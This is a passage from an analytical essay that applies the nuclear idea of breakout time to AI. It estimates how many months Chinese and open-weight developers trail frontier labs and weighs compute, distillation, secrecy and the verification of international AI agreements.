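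Saudi Arabia is further from a bomb. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in September 2023 that if Iran got a bomb, his country would "have to get one". He was also seeking a US defence pact at the time. Volpe notes that Saudi officials had made similar threats for over a decade while taking few steps towards the technology. By his theory, the kingdom has too little latency to bargain well.

The United States and Saudi Arabia now have a nuclear deal, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as significant but uncertain. Its effect on latency will depend mainly on whether it leads to enrichment or reprocessing in Saudi Arabia.

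Both countries' leverage also depends on American opposition to new nuclear powers. Fuhrmann points out that President Trump has endorsed a Japanese bomb in the past. If the United States came to welcome bombs for its allies, a threat to build one would no longer win concessions, and South Korea would lose one of its main reasons to stop at latency.

### How a published figure changes behaviour

Governments use estimates of latency as threats. In 1973 Spain showed Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, a study indicating that it could build a bomb quickly, hoping to get more American protection. Joe Biden warned China's leader, Xi Jinping, that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" because he wanted Xi to restrain North Korea. The estimate was vague, but that mattered less than whether Xi believed it.

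Iran could let others make the threat for it. Levite and Dalton warn that a threshold state can use the IAEA to document its progress, since inspectors' reports give its claims authority. Anyone could calculate a shorter breakout time from the latest uranium stock figures, so Iran gained leverage without saying it wanted a bomb. In February 2024 a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation went further, comparing the country's nuclear capabilities to the parts of a car that it had already made.

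The same figures put pressure on Iran's opponents to act. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly drew a red line that Levite and Dalton place at 20 percent enrichment. A state can learn from a public limit both what may provoke an attack and how far it can safely go. Iran then kept down its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, although it was also negotiating over sanctions. It enriched well past 20 percent in 2021, and Israel did not attack for another four years. That delay probably made later warnings less believable.

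Publicity can also make it harder for a state to back down. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that states caught working towards a bomb are more likely to comply if they can deny having broken the rules. Publicly claiming that a state has decided to build a bomb takes away that deniability, while publishing its breakout time preserves it, because a breakout time describes what the state's plants could do and is not an accusation.

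Governments therefore have reasons to slant their estimates. A state seeking concessions wants to look close to a bomb, or further away if it fears an attack. Its opponents may exaggerate the danger to win support for sanctions or play it down to avoid a war. Even a government's private information can be wrong, as when Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein progress that was not technically feasible. An estimate based on inspectors' measurements is harder to distort, but a state that expects to be bombed if its breakout time is short has a reason to put its next centrifuges where inspectors cannot count them.

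## Measuring how far behind follower AI developers are

Unlike a state trying to build its first bomb, an AI developer trying to match the leaders has a moving goal, because the leaders keep releasing better models. Analysts therefore measure lag, the time a follower takes to reach a capability after a leader does. At the end of 2026, the leaders are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Analysts most often compare them with two groups of followers, Chinese developers and the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. These groups overlap, since the best open-weight models are Chinese.

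### The latest estimates

The most recent estimate, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

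These numbers depend on the day chosen. Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) and released the weights on 4 November. Its lag was about 52 days at launch, 64 days when the weights were released and 93 days by 3 December. A lag counted to the present grows by a day every day until the follower's next release.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, the method that Smith and Spaniel applied to nuclear proficiency. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, this lets Epoch rate a model from whichever tests it has taken. Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January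 2026, up from three months in a study the previous October. Epoch's separate comparison by country found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The longer period probably explains most of the difference.

Two government bodies have measured the gap with their own tests. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in five fields and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. In a July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compared V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models and found the two Chinese models four to seven months behind. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind through most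 of 2025.

| Estimate | Followers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months |
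| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

A single model can lag by different amounts on different tasks. On AISI's 70 short cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as a Claude model released five months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that simulation, V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier, which had not been at the frontier even when it was new. GLM-5.2 was also further behind on the simulated attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but the results suggest that followers match the leaders on short tasks before they can sustain long ones.

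A broad index can also hide a model's weakness in one subject. By Raschka's method, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out in July. Its cyber results were much worse, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. In a test of 41 real software flaws, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

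Some sources report the gap in points, which don't convert to months at a fixed rate. In early 2026, open-weight models were 8 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Epoch found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would be about seven months, but the reported lag was four. This may be partly because the frontier rises in steps. If the best closed model scores 145 until a new one scores 158, and an open-weight model scores 150 four months later, the open-weight model is 8 points behind but only four months behind, because no closed model had reached 150 until the new one came out. The frontier may also have been rising faster than 14 points a year by 2026.

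Gaps in points can change quickly. In October, Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3, according to the Chinese technology commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind again because American companies had released stronger models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

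A reasonable estimate of the lag for the best Chinese models at the end of 2026 is three to eight months. Three months fits broad public benchmarks, and eight fits long or unfamiliar tasks. The eight-month figure may already be out of date, since CAISI's estimate came before either of the Kimi models.

### Computing power and algorithms

A follower needs computing hardware, good algorithms, data and skilled people. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. It estimates a smaller gap between top companies, with a leading US developer having about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Smaller Chinese developers are much further behind. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

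Better algorithms make up for some of this, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a follower gets these improvements as soon as the leader does, the time it has to wait before it can match a given model is:

wait in years = ln(leader's training compute ÷ follower's training compute) ÷ ln 6

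A follower with half the leader's training compute would lag the leader by about five months. The lag would be about eight months with 3.5 times less compute and about 15 months with ten times less. A lag of three to eight months would be expected if the follower trained with between a third and two-thirds of the leader's compute and got no other help.

That is closer to parity than the totals for whole countries or companies suggest, but a developer uses only part of its hardware to train any one model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 30,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in a little over three months. A large Chinese company could plausibly commit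 that many chips for that long.

A follower with few chips has a harder time running experiments. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers have to test new algorithms before they know which ones work. Such a follower can copy an algorithm the leader has published more easily than it can discover the next one.

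Leaders have become more careful about what they publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. If secrecy works, followers will get the sixfold yearly gain later than leaders, and the formula will underestimate their wait.

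### Data, people and outside help

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide the sources of Chinese progress into two groups. The homegrown group consists of China's own computing power, talent and data. The other consists of what China gets from the United States:

- smuggled chips
- training on the outputs of American models
- purchased training environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model can practise
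- espionage and researchers who return home
- help from American models in doing the research itself

This division matters for forecasting because a follower would lose some of these inputs if the leaders stopped supplying them. Two developers equally far behind could then have very different prospects of catching up.

Nobody has reliably measured the talent gap in months. *America First*, an American commentary on the Kimi K3 release, describes the Chinese teams as extremely talented and credits them with techniques that have become central to American models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have built products on top of Chinese open models. Ideas and products therefore move in both directions. As AI does more of the research, though, developers short of chips are increasingly short of researchers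 too.

### Distillation as a purchased shortcut

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and turned them into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's models. The case comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it in training.

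Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, is the nearest AI equivalent to buying centrifuges from the Khan network, but it takes less skill to benefit from. Libya received drawings that it could not turn into working machines. A student model can learn from the teacher's answers even if its developer doesn't know how the teacher produced them. The developer still needs chips and a capable model to train, and distillation doesn't reproduce everything the teacher can do.

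Distillation also can't start until the developer has access to the teacher model. A follower that relied on distillation alone would always lag by at least the time it takes to collect the teacher's answers, train on them and test the result. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on the method could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. US officials had raised the matter in July at talks in Chengdu, where Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual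 property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own changes to the model's architecture.

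Kimi K3's weak cyber results might support the American view, and The Decoder, a technology site, argues that they fit the accusations of distillation. A likely mechanism is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a model trained on their outputs would have few good examples to learn from. But Moonshot may just have put less work into cyber skills.

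K3.1 Pro provides some evidence that distillation from Anthropic's newest models was not the main source of Moonshot's progress. 佘 points out that Moonshot improved its model after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. If such distillation were the main source of progress, one would expect the lag to have grown, but K3.1 Pro's lag when its weights came out was a month shorter than K3's had been. Moonshot would also have had only 52 days to learn from Fable 5.1 before launching a model with a similar score. However, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it may have inherited whatever K3 learned from American models, and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier.

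Distillation has probably shortened the lag, but public evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause. The next few releases will be a better test, because the United States is tightening chip controls and restricting distillation at the same time. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. If that happens, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

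### Tests that followers can prepare for

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, or publish only the benchmarks on which it does well. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Because Moonshot chose the benchmarks, these counts are weak evidence of how K3 would do on other work.

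A small difference in public scores doesn't show how long a follower would need to catch up. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent in October. If a leader gets 95 percent of questions right and a follower gets 92.3 percent, the follower makes about 50 percent more mistakes, and removing the extra ones could take months.

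To try to keep tuning from affecting its result, CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing any scores, and two of them used questions that were not fully public, according to the newsletter Live in the Future. DeepSeek's eight-month lag on these tests suggests that public benchmarks overstate its ability, though CAISI may also have picked subjects in which DeepSeek was weaker.

### Models that the leaders have not released

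All these estimates start from the day a leader's model became public. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. A better estimate would allow for the time each developer kept its model private:

actual lag = lag between releases + time the leader held its model − time the follower held its model

If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 for two months before releasing it, and Moonshot had K3.1 Pro for two weeks before its launch, the lag would be about 98 days rather than the 52 days between launches. These holding times are invented because the companies rarely publish the real ones. The nuclear estimates had the opposite problem because the follower had the hidden facilities.

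This error grows when leaders delay or cancel releases, as Parrack notes OpenAI has done. Followers could then catch up with every public model while falling further behind the private ones. Leaders could help by publishing measurements that don't depend on a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan points out that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in ability.

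A month of lag also represents more progress than it used to. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast. At twice the earlier rate, a four-month lag represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.

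### Matching a score and using the model

A follower that matches a leader's score may still be unable to run as many copies of its model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. On Epoch's index, the Chinese lag has never fallen below four months, so the prediction of a match was too early. The prediction about computing power has held up better. Parrack estimates that if both countries had equally good models, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China.

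The same hardware also speeds up research. Parrack thinks a company with 3.5 times the computing power of a rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast, even if their models were equally capable. The gain is smaller than the difference in hardware because researchers can't do all their work in parallel. A follower with less computing power would therefore tend to fall behind again after catching up, unless it could keep copying the leader.

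More efficient models offset part of the disadvantage of having fewer chips. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost per task of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, at advertised prices. Prices also reflect profit margins and subsidies, so V4 Pro probably doesn't need 45 times less computing. But even if it needs a third as much per task, a country with a ninth of the chips could do a third as many tasks as its rival.

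## Whether a breakout time for AI developers is meaningful

A first bomb is a fixed goal. Iran needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for one, however many warheads the United States has, and that amount stays the same while Iran enriches. A developer trying to match the leading AI companies has a moving goal, so "how long until the follower catches up?" can refer to three different quantities:

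- Time to a named capability is how long the follower needs to reach a level that someone has specified in advance, such as passing a particular test.
- Current lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level.
- Time to parity is how long it will be until the follower's best model is as good as the leader's best model on the same day.

Breakout time is how long a developer would need to reach a specified capability. The estimates of three to eight months for Chinese developers are lags, meaning how far they are behind the leaders, and don't show when they will catch up or whether they ever will.

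### A follower with a tenth of the computing power

Suppose a leader has just reached some capability, and a follower can train with only a tenth of the computing power the leader used. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed sixfold a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. The follower gets these gains as soon as the leader does, and neither adds hardware. The requirement has to fall tenfold before the follower can meet it:

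time to the capability = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months

By then the leader's algorithms are also ten times as efficient. Multiplying computing power by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, and the leader still has ten times as much of it as the follower. The follower has reached the named capability but is no closer to parity. The general formula is:

time to parity = ln(leader's advantage) ÷ ln(follower's yearly growth ÷ leader's yearly growth)

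Both growth rates are for effective compute. If they are equal, the divisor is zero and the follower never reaches parity. If the follower built data centres fast enough to double the ratio of its effective compute to the leader's every year, it would reach parity in 3.3 years.

A lag can shrink even if the follower isn't gaining on the leader. If both developers also quadruple their computing power every year, the follower reaches the capability in under nine months instead of 15, but the leader's advantage is still tenfold.

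The table changes one assumption of the original example at a time.

| Change | Time to the named capability | Leader's advantage in effective compute at that date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 10-fold |
| Automated research doubles the pace for both | 8 months | 10-fold |
| Automated research doubles the pace for the leader only | 15 months | 100-fold |
| Secrecy delays every gain by six months | 21 months | about 25-fold |
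| The follower steals the model | as long as the theft takes | 10-fold, though both have the same model at first |

The third row shows how a breakout time can mislead. The follower reaches the capability on the same date as before, but it is much further behind by then, and its lag grows by six months every year.

AI may already be speeding up AI development at Anthropic, where METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. A follower short of chips would probably get less of this benefit unless the leader's resulting ideas leaked.

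A follower that steals the leader's newest model catches up immediately but doesn't gain the means to stay level. It then falls another month behind every month until it can train a better model itself. In the example this takes 15 months, by which time the follower is 15 months behind again. It could do better by using the stolen model to speed up its own research.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy of using smuggled chips and stolen advances, which could keep China one or two years behind the United States instead of four or five. Both gaps are longer than the lags analysts have since measured, so the post may have underestimated either China's own developers or how much they learn from American ones.

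Openly released weights give followers a similar shortcut. Anyone with enough hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro can download a model about three months behind the public frontier on broad benchmarks. Even a developer that could never have trained K3.1 Pro can get any of its capabilities almost immediately.

### What happens if the leader stops

The example assumes that better algorithms keep arriving at the same rate whatever the leader does. This can't be right if the follower gets most of them from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts completely and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, then

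catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is how much faster the follower was advancing through diffusion than through its own research when the leader halted.

Two followers with the same lag could have different breakout times. A follower that is six months behind and has been keeping pace needs about 12 months to catch up if four-fifths of its progress comes from diffusion (u = 4), but only six if all its progress comes from its own research.

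Nobody has measured how much of any follower's progress comes from diffusion. Gan took a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated what share of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for the two figures to be consistent.

### Capabilities that matter whoever is ahead

The best argument for measuring breakout time in AI is that some capabilities are dangerous in themselves. A criminal group that wants to break into a hospital's computers needs a model that can do it, whether or not a better one exists. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument more broadly in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. He thinks advanced AI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers,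 but could help individuals and small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons. If he is right, the most important date is when such groups first get a capable enough model, which has little to do with parity between the United States and China.

Even these thresholds may move. Defenders can use the leader's better models to find and fix flaws in their software, so a model that could break into a network this year might fail next year. The threshold for biological threats is probably more stable, because vaccines and other defences usually take much longer to improve than software.

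### Agreements that would fix the threshold

If governments agreed to cap AI capabilities and everyone complied, the frontier would stop moving, and a follower's time to parity would be the time it needed to reach the cap. The governments would also need to know how long a cheater would take to exceed the cap and how soon they would notice the violation, the same warning-time problem that nuclear inspectors have with a secret enrichment plant.

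A plateau in AI progress could also give followers a fixed goal. Brookings describes an argument that the right chip export policy depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence, which would be hard to imitate quickly, or plateaus for a long period.

The clearest example of a breakout time under an agreement comes from Gan's model, in which two countries stop improving their AI for 36 months but keep building data centres. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower starts six months behind. If it begins cheating on the first day, it passes the leader, which is still keeping to the pause, after 12 months. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' declared AI models is the same on all three dates, so analysts who tracked only that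 gap would not see the breakout time getting shorter.

Inspection rules that work at the start of the pause can therefore fail later. If inspectors take ten months to detect cheating, the leader has two months' warning at first and none after a year. Closer rivals also need less time to pass the leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would pass it in 4.4 months.

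Gan also calculates how much inspection would make cheating unattractive. With the costs and benefits he assumes, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time, but about two in three attempts would then succeed. As breakout time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep even that chance. After about 19 months, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of inspections would delay that point to about 32 months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts for a real treaty.

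Passing the frozen leader may not help the follower much, either. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Breakout time matters here only if the follower can use its temporary lead. Fearon thinks even a large AI advantage would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival, which is a reason to doubt that the follower could. But as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, political leaders act on what they believe. A government that expected its rival's lead to be decisive might attack first even if it was wrong.

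The starting gap is also negotiable. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A deal that let China catch up would reduce the breakout time to zero under Gan's first definition, because any secret progress would immediately put the cheater ahead. The parties would instead have to define how big a lead is decisive and measure the time needed to gain it. In Gan's example, an agreement between equals could last about 12 months if a decisive lead takes a year's worth of full-speed progress. If it takes only six months' worth, neither country has a good reason to sign.

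### Figures in other proposals

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a deal between the United States and China in 2029 that would delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project that used the rest to break the deal would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

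The estimate of over a decade is far longer than the earlier example would suggest. A project with 1.5 percent of the computing power first used to reach a capability would reach it in about two years and four months if algorithms improved sixfold a year. Much of the difference must come from the goal, since a decisive advantage probably requires much better AI than anyone had when the cheating began. The rest depends on how fast the secret project's algorithms improve. The deal would make all AI research public, so the project could use every advance open developers published. The estimate is therefore plausible only if those advances are fairly slow or don't help a project with so few chips.

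Other proposals use a similar calculation to set how much notice a country must give before leaving an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a limit on the computing power used for training. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre built so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which would let a member leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest gigawatt-scale project now planned would take 12 months.

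The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires a country to give a year's notice before leaving and to give up its large groups of chips during that year. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave after ninety days with its enrichment plants intact. The draft's requirement is meant to lengthen a departing country's breakout time, while Finke's notice period only gives the other countries enough time to respond.

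An agreement can be stable even when breakout times are short. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable type of agreement is the one in which defecting first least improves a country's chance of winning the race. If every country can restart quickly, a cheater gains little by going first, provided the others notice. The same reasoning applies to disarmed nuclear powers that could all rebuild their weapons.

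### No fixed amount to measure

Nuclear analysts start from a quantity set by physics and a long-standing IAEA convention, but AI has no equivalent. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in the published version of the draft treaty, set limits on the number of operations used in training and would enforce them by tracking chips. But the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 30,000 chips a little over three months. If the number of operations needed falls sixfold each year, about 140 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after three years, and four chips could after five years.

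Five more years at that rate is a bold assumption, especially under an agreement that slowed research. Scher and colleagues would ban dangerous research partly to keep their limits verifiable, and they accept that new ways of developing AI could weaken the agreement. Finke says limiting computing power alone would not pause progress. Alexander thinks agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible once a university has enough computing power to train a dangerous model.

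Although a low limit on training compute fails sooner, a high one may not cover the models that matter. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit at that level would not have prevented their training.

Counting hardware doesn't show what it is used for. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes have specialised, visible plants, but civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders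 can verify and audit.

Martin and Kelly's view is more convincing for the largest training runs, which need huge data centres, than for small ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or methods for spreading a training run across many sites, could make verification much harder. An inspection system built for today's data centres might therefore not stay useful for long.

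A state's breakout time usually changes over months, as it installs centrifuges or builds up its stock, but a leak can cut an AI developer's time from 15 months to a day because models can be copied quickly. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that someone steals the model in the worked example or releases its weights, there is about a one in four chance that this happens before the 15 months are up. An estimate should give that probability alongside the number of months.

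The leader's advantage may also compound. An American warhead doesn't help the United States build the next one faster, but a better AI model can help its developer build the next model. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 AI will probably become good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, the rate of progress assumed in a 15-month estimate made in December 2026 will be out of date before the 15 months end in March 2028.

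### Comparing chips with centrifuges

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. Chips resemble centrifuges in several ways. Both are hard to make, and a large project needs thousands of them in buildings that are difficult to hide. Inspectors can also multiply their number by the output of each to get a yearly capacity. For a single training run, this gives a formula much like the one for enrichment:

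training time = operations needed ÷ operations the chips can do per year

The comparison fails mainly because the amount of work required can change quickly for AI. Producing a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes the same amount of enrichment work in 2026 as it did in 2015, while the number of operations needed for a given AI capability may have fallen by more than half since the spring. An analyst therefore has to forecast the figure rather than look it up.

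Capacity is also less useful for estimating how long research will take than how long enrichment will take. Doubling a state's centrifuges halves the time it needs for a given amount of enrichment, but under Gan's assumption about research, doubling the computing power makes progress only about 40 percent faster. The formula leaves out this research and covers only the final training run, which can be a small part of the work.

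Chips are easier to redirect than centrifuges. A state that wants weapons-grade uranium from a civilian plant has to rearrange its centrifuges or feed uranium through them again, which inspectors can see. A company can switch chips from serving customers to training a new model without any change visible from outside. It can also rent chips in another country, so it may have much more computing capacity than its own hardware provides.

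### Comparing released weights with stored enrichment work

A stock of enriched uranium shortens breakout time because much of the enrichment work is already done. Similarly, a follower that downloads released model weights can start from the results of an expensive training run.

The remaining work is much harder to calculate for AI, however. Holdren's figures give the separative work left to get uranium from 5 percent to weapons grade. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much further training would turn one model into a better one. Moonshot trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, but that is one case, and some improvements may require training a new model from the beginning. An analyst therefore can't calculate breakout time by subtracting the value of the weights from the total and dividing the remainder by the number of chips.

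A government can also give up its uranium, as Iran did with most of its stock under the 2015 deal, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't recall the copies. Inspectors who confirmed that a company had deleted a model would not know whether another copy existed, because copying a model, unlike removing uranium, leaves no shortfall in the inventory. A treaty could still limit new training, but it would have to treat every capability in a released model as permanently available to anyone with the chips to run it.

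A follower that copies a model's weights still needs chips to run it. A small group might need only a few machines to use a model for a cyberattack, but for a government that wanted a million AI workers, the time to build data centres could matter more than the time to get the weights.

### When the number could inform a decision

A breakout time for AI is useful only if it refers to a capability that people can test, such as finishing AISI's 32-step simulated network attack without help, rather than to a threshold like "matches the frontier". The estimate also has to specify the follower's chips, how soon the follower gets new algorithms and whether it can start from someone else's weights. Because these inputs change quickly, the estimate needs an expiry date. In Gan's example, even a pause that everyone obeys shortens the breakout time by more than three months in the first year.

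Within those limits, the calculation can help officials compare policies. Under the assumptions of the worked example, halving a follower's computing power adds less than five months to its time to any new capability, however far behind it starts. Keeping algorithms secret for five months longer has about the same effect. In Gan's model, which starts from a breakout time of 12 months, secrecy has a somewhat larger effect than limits on research capacity. Halving the rate at which ideas spread adds 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. By either calculation, a modest tightening of chip controls alone won't add two years.

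A breakout time is probably most useful for setting a deadline for defenders. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If a company finds that its newest model can break into a common type of server, the people who maintain those servers should expect anyone to be able to download a model with a similar ability within about four to seven months of the company's release. They would have longer if the company held the model back, and much less time if someone stole it.
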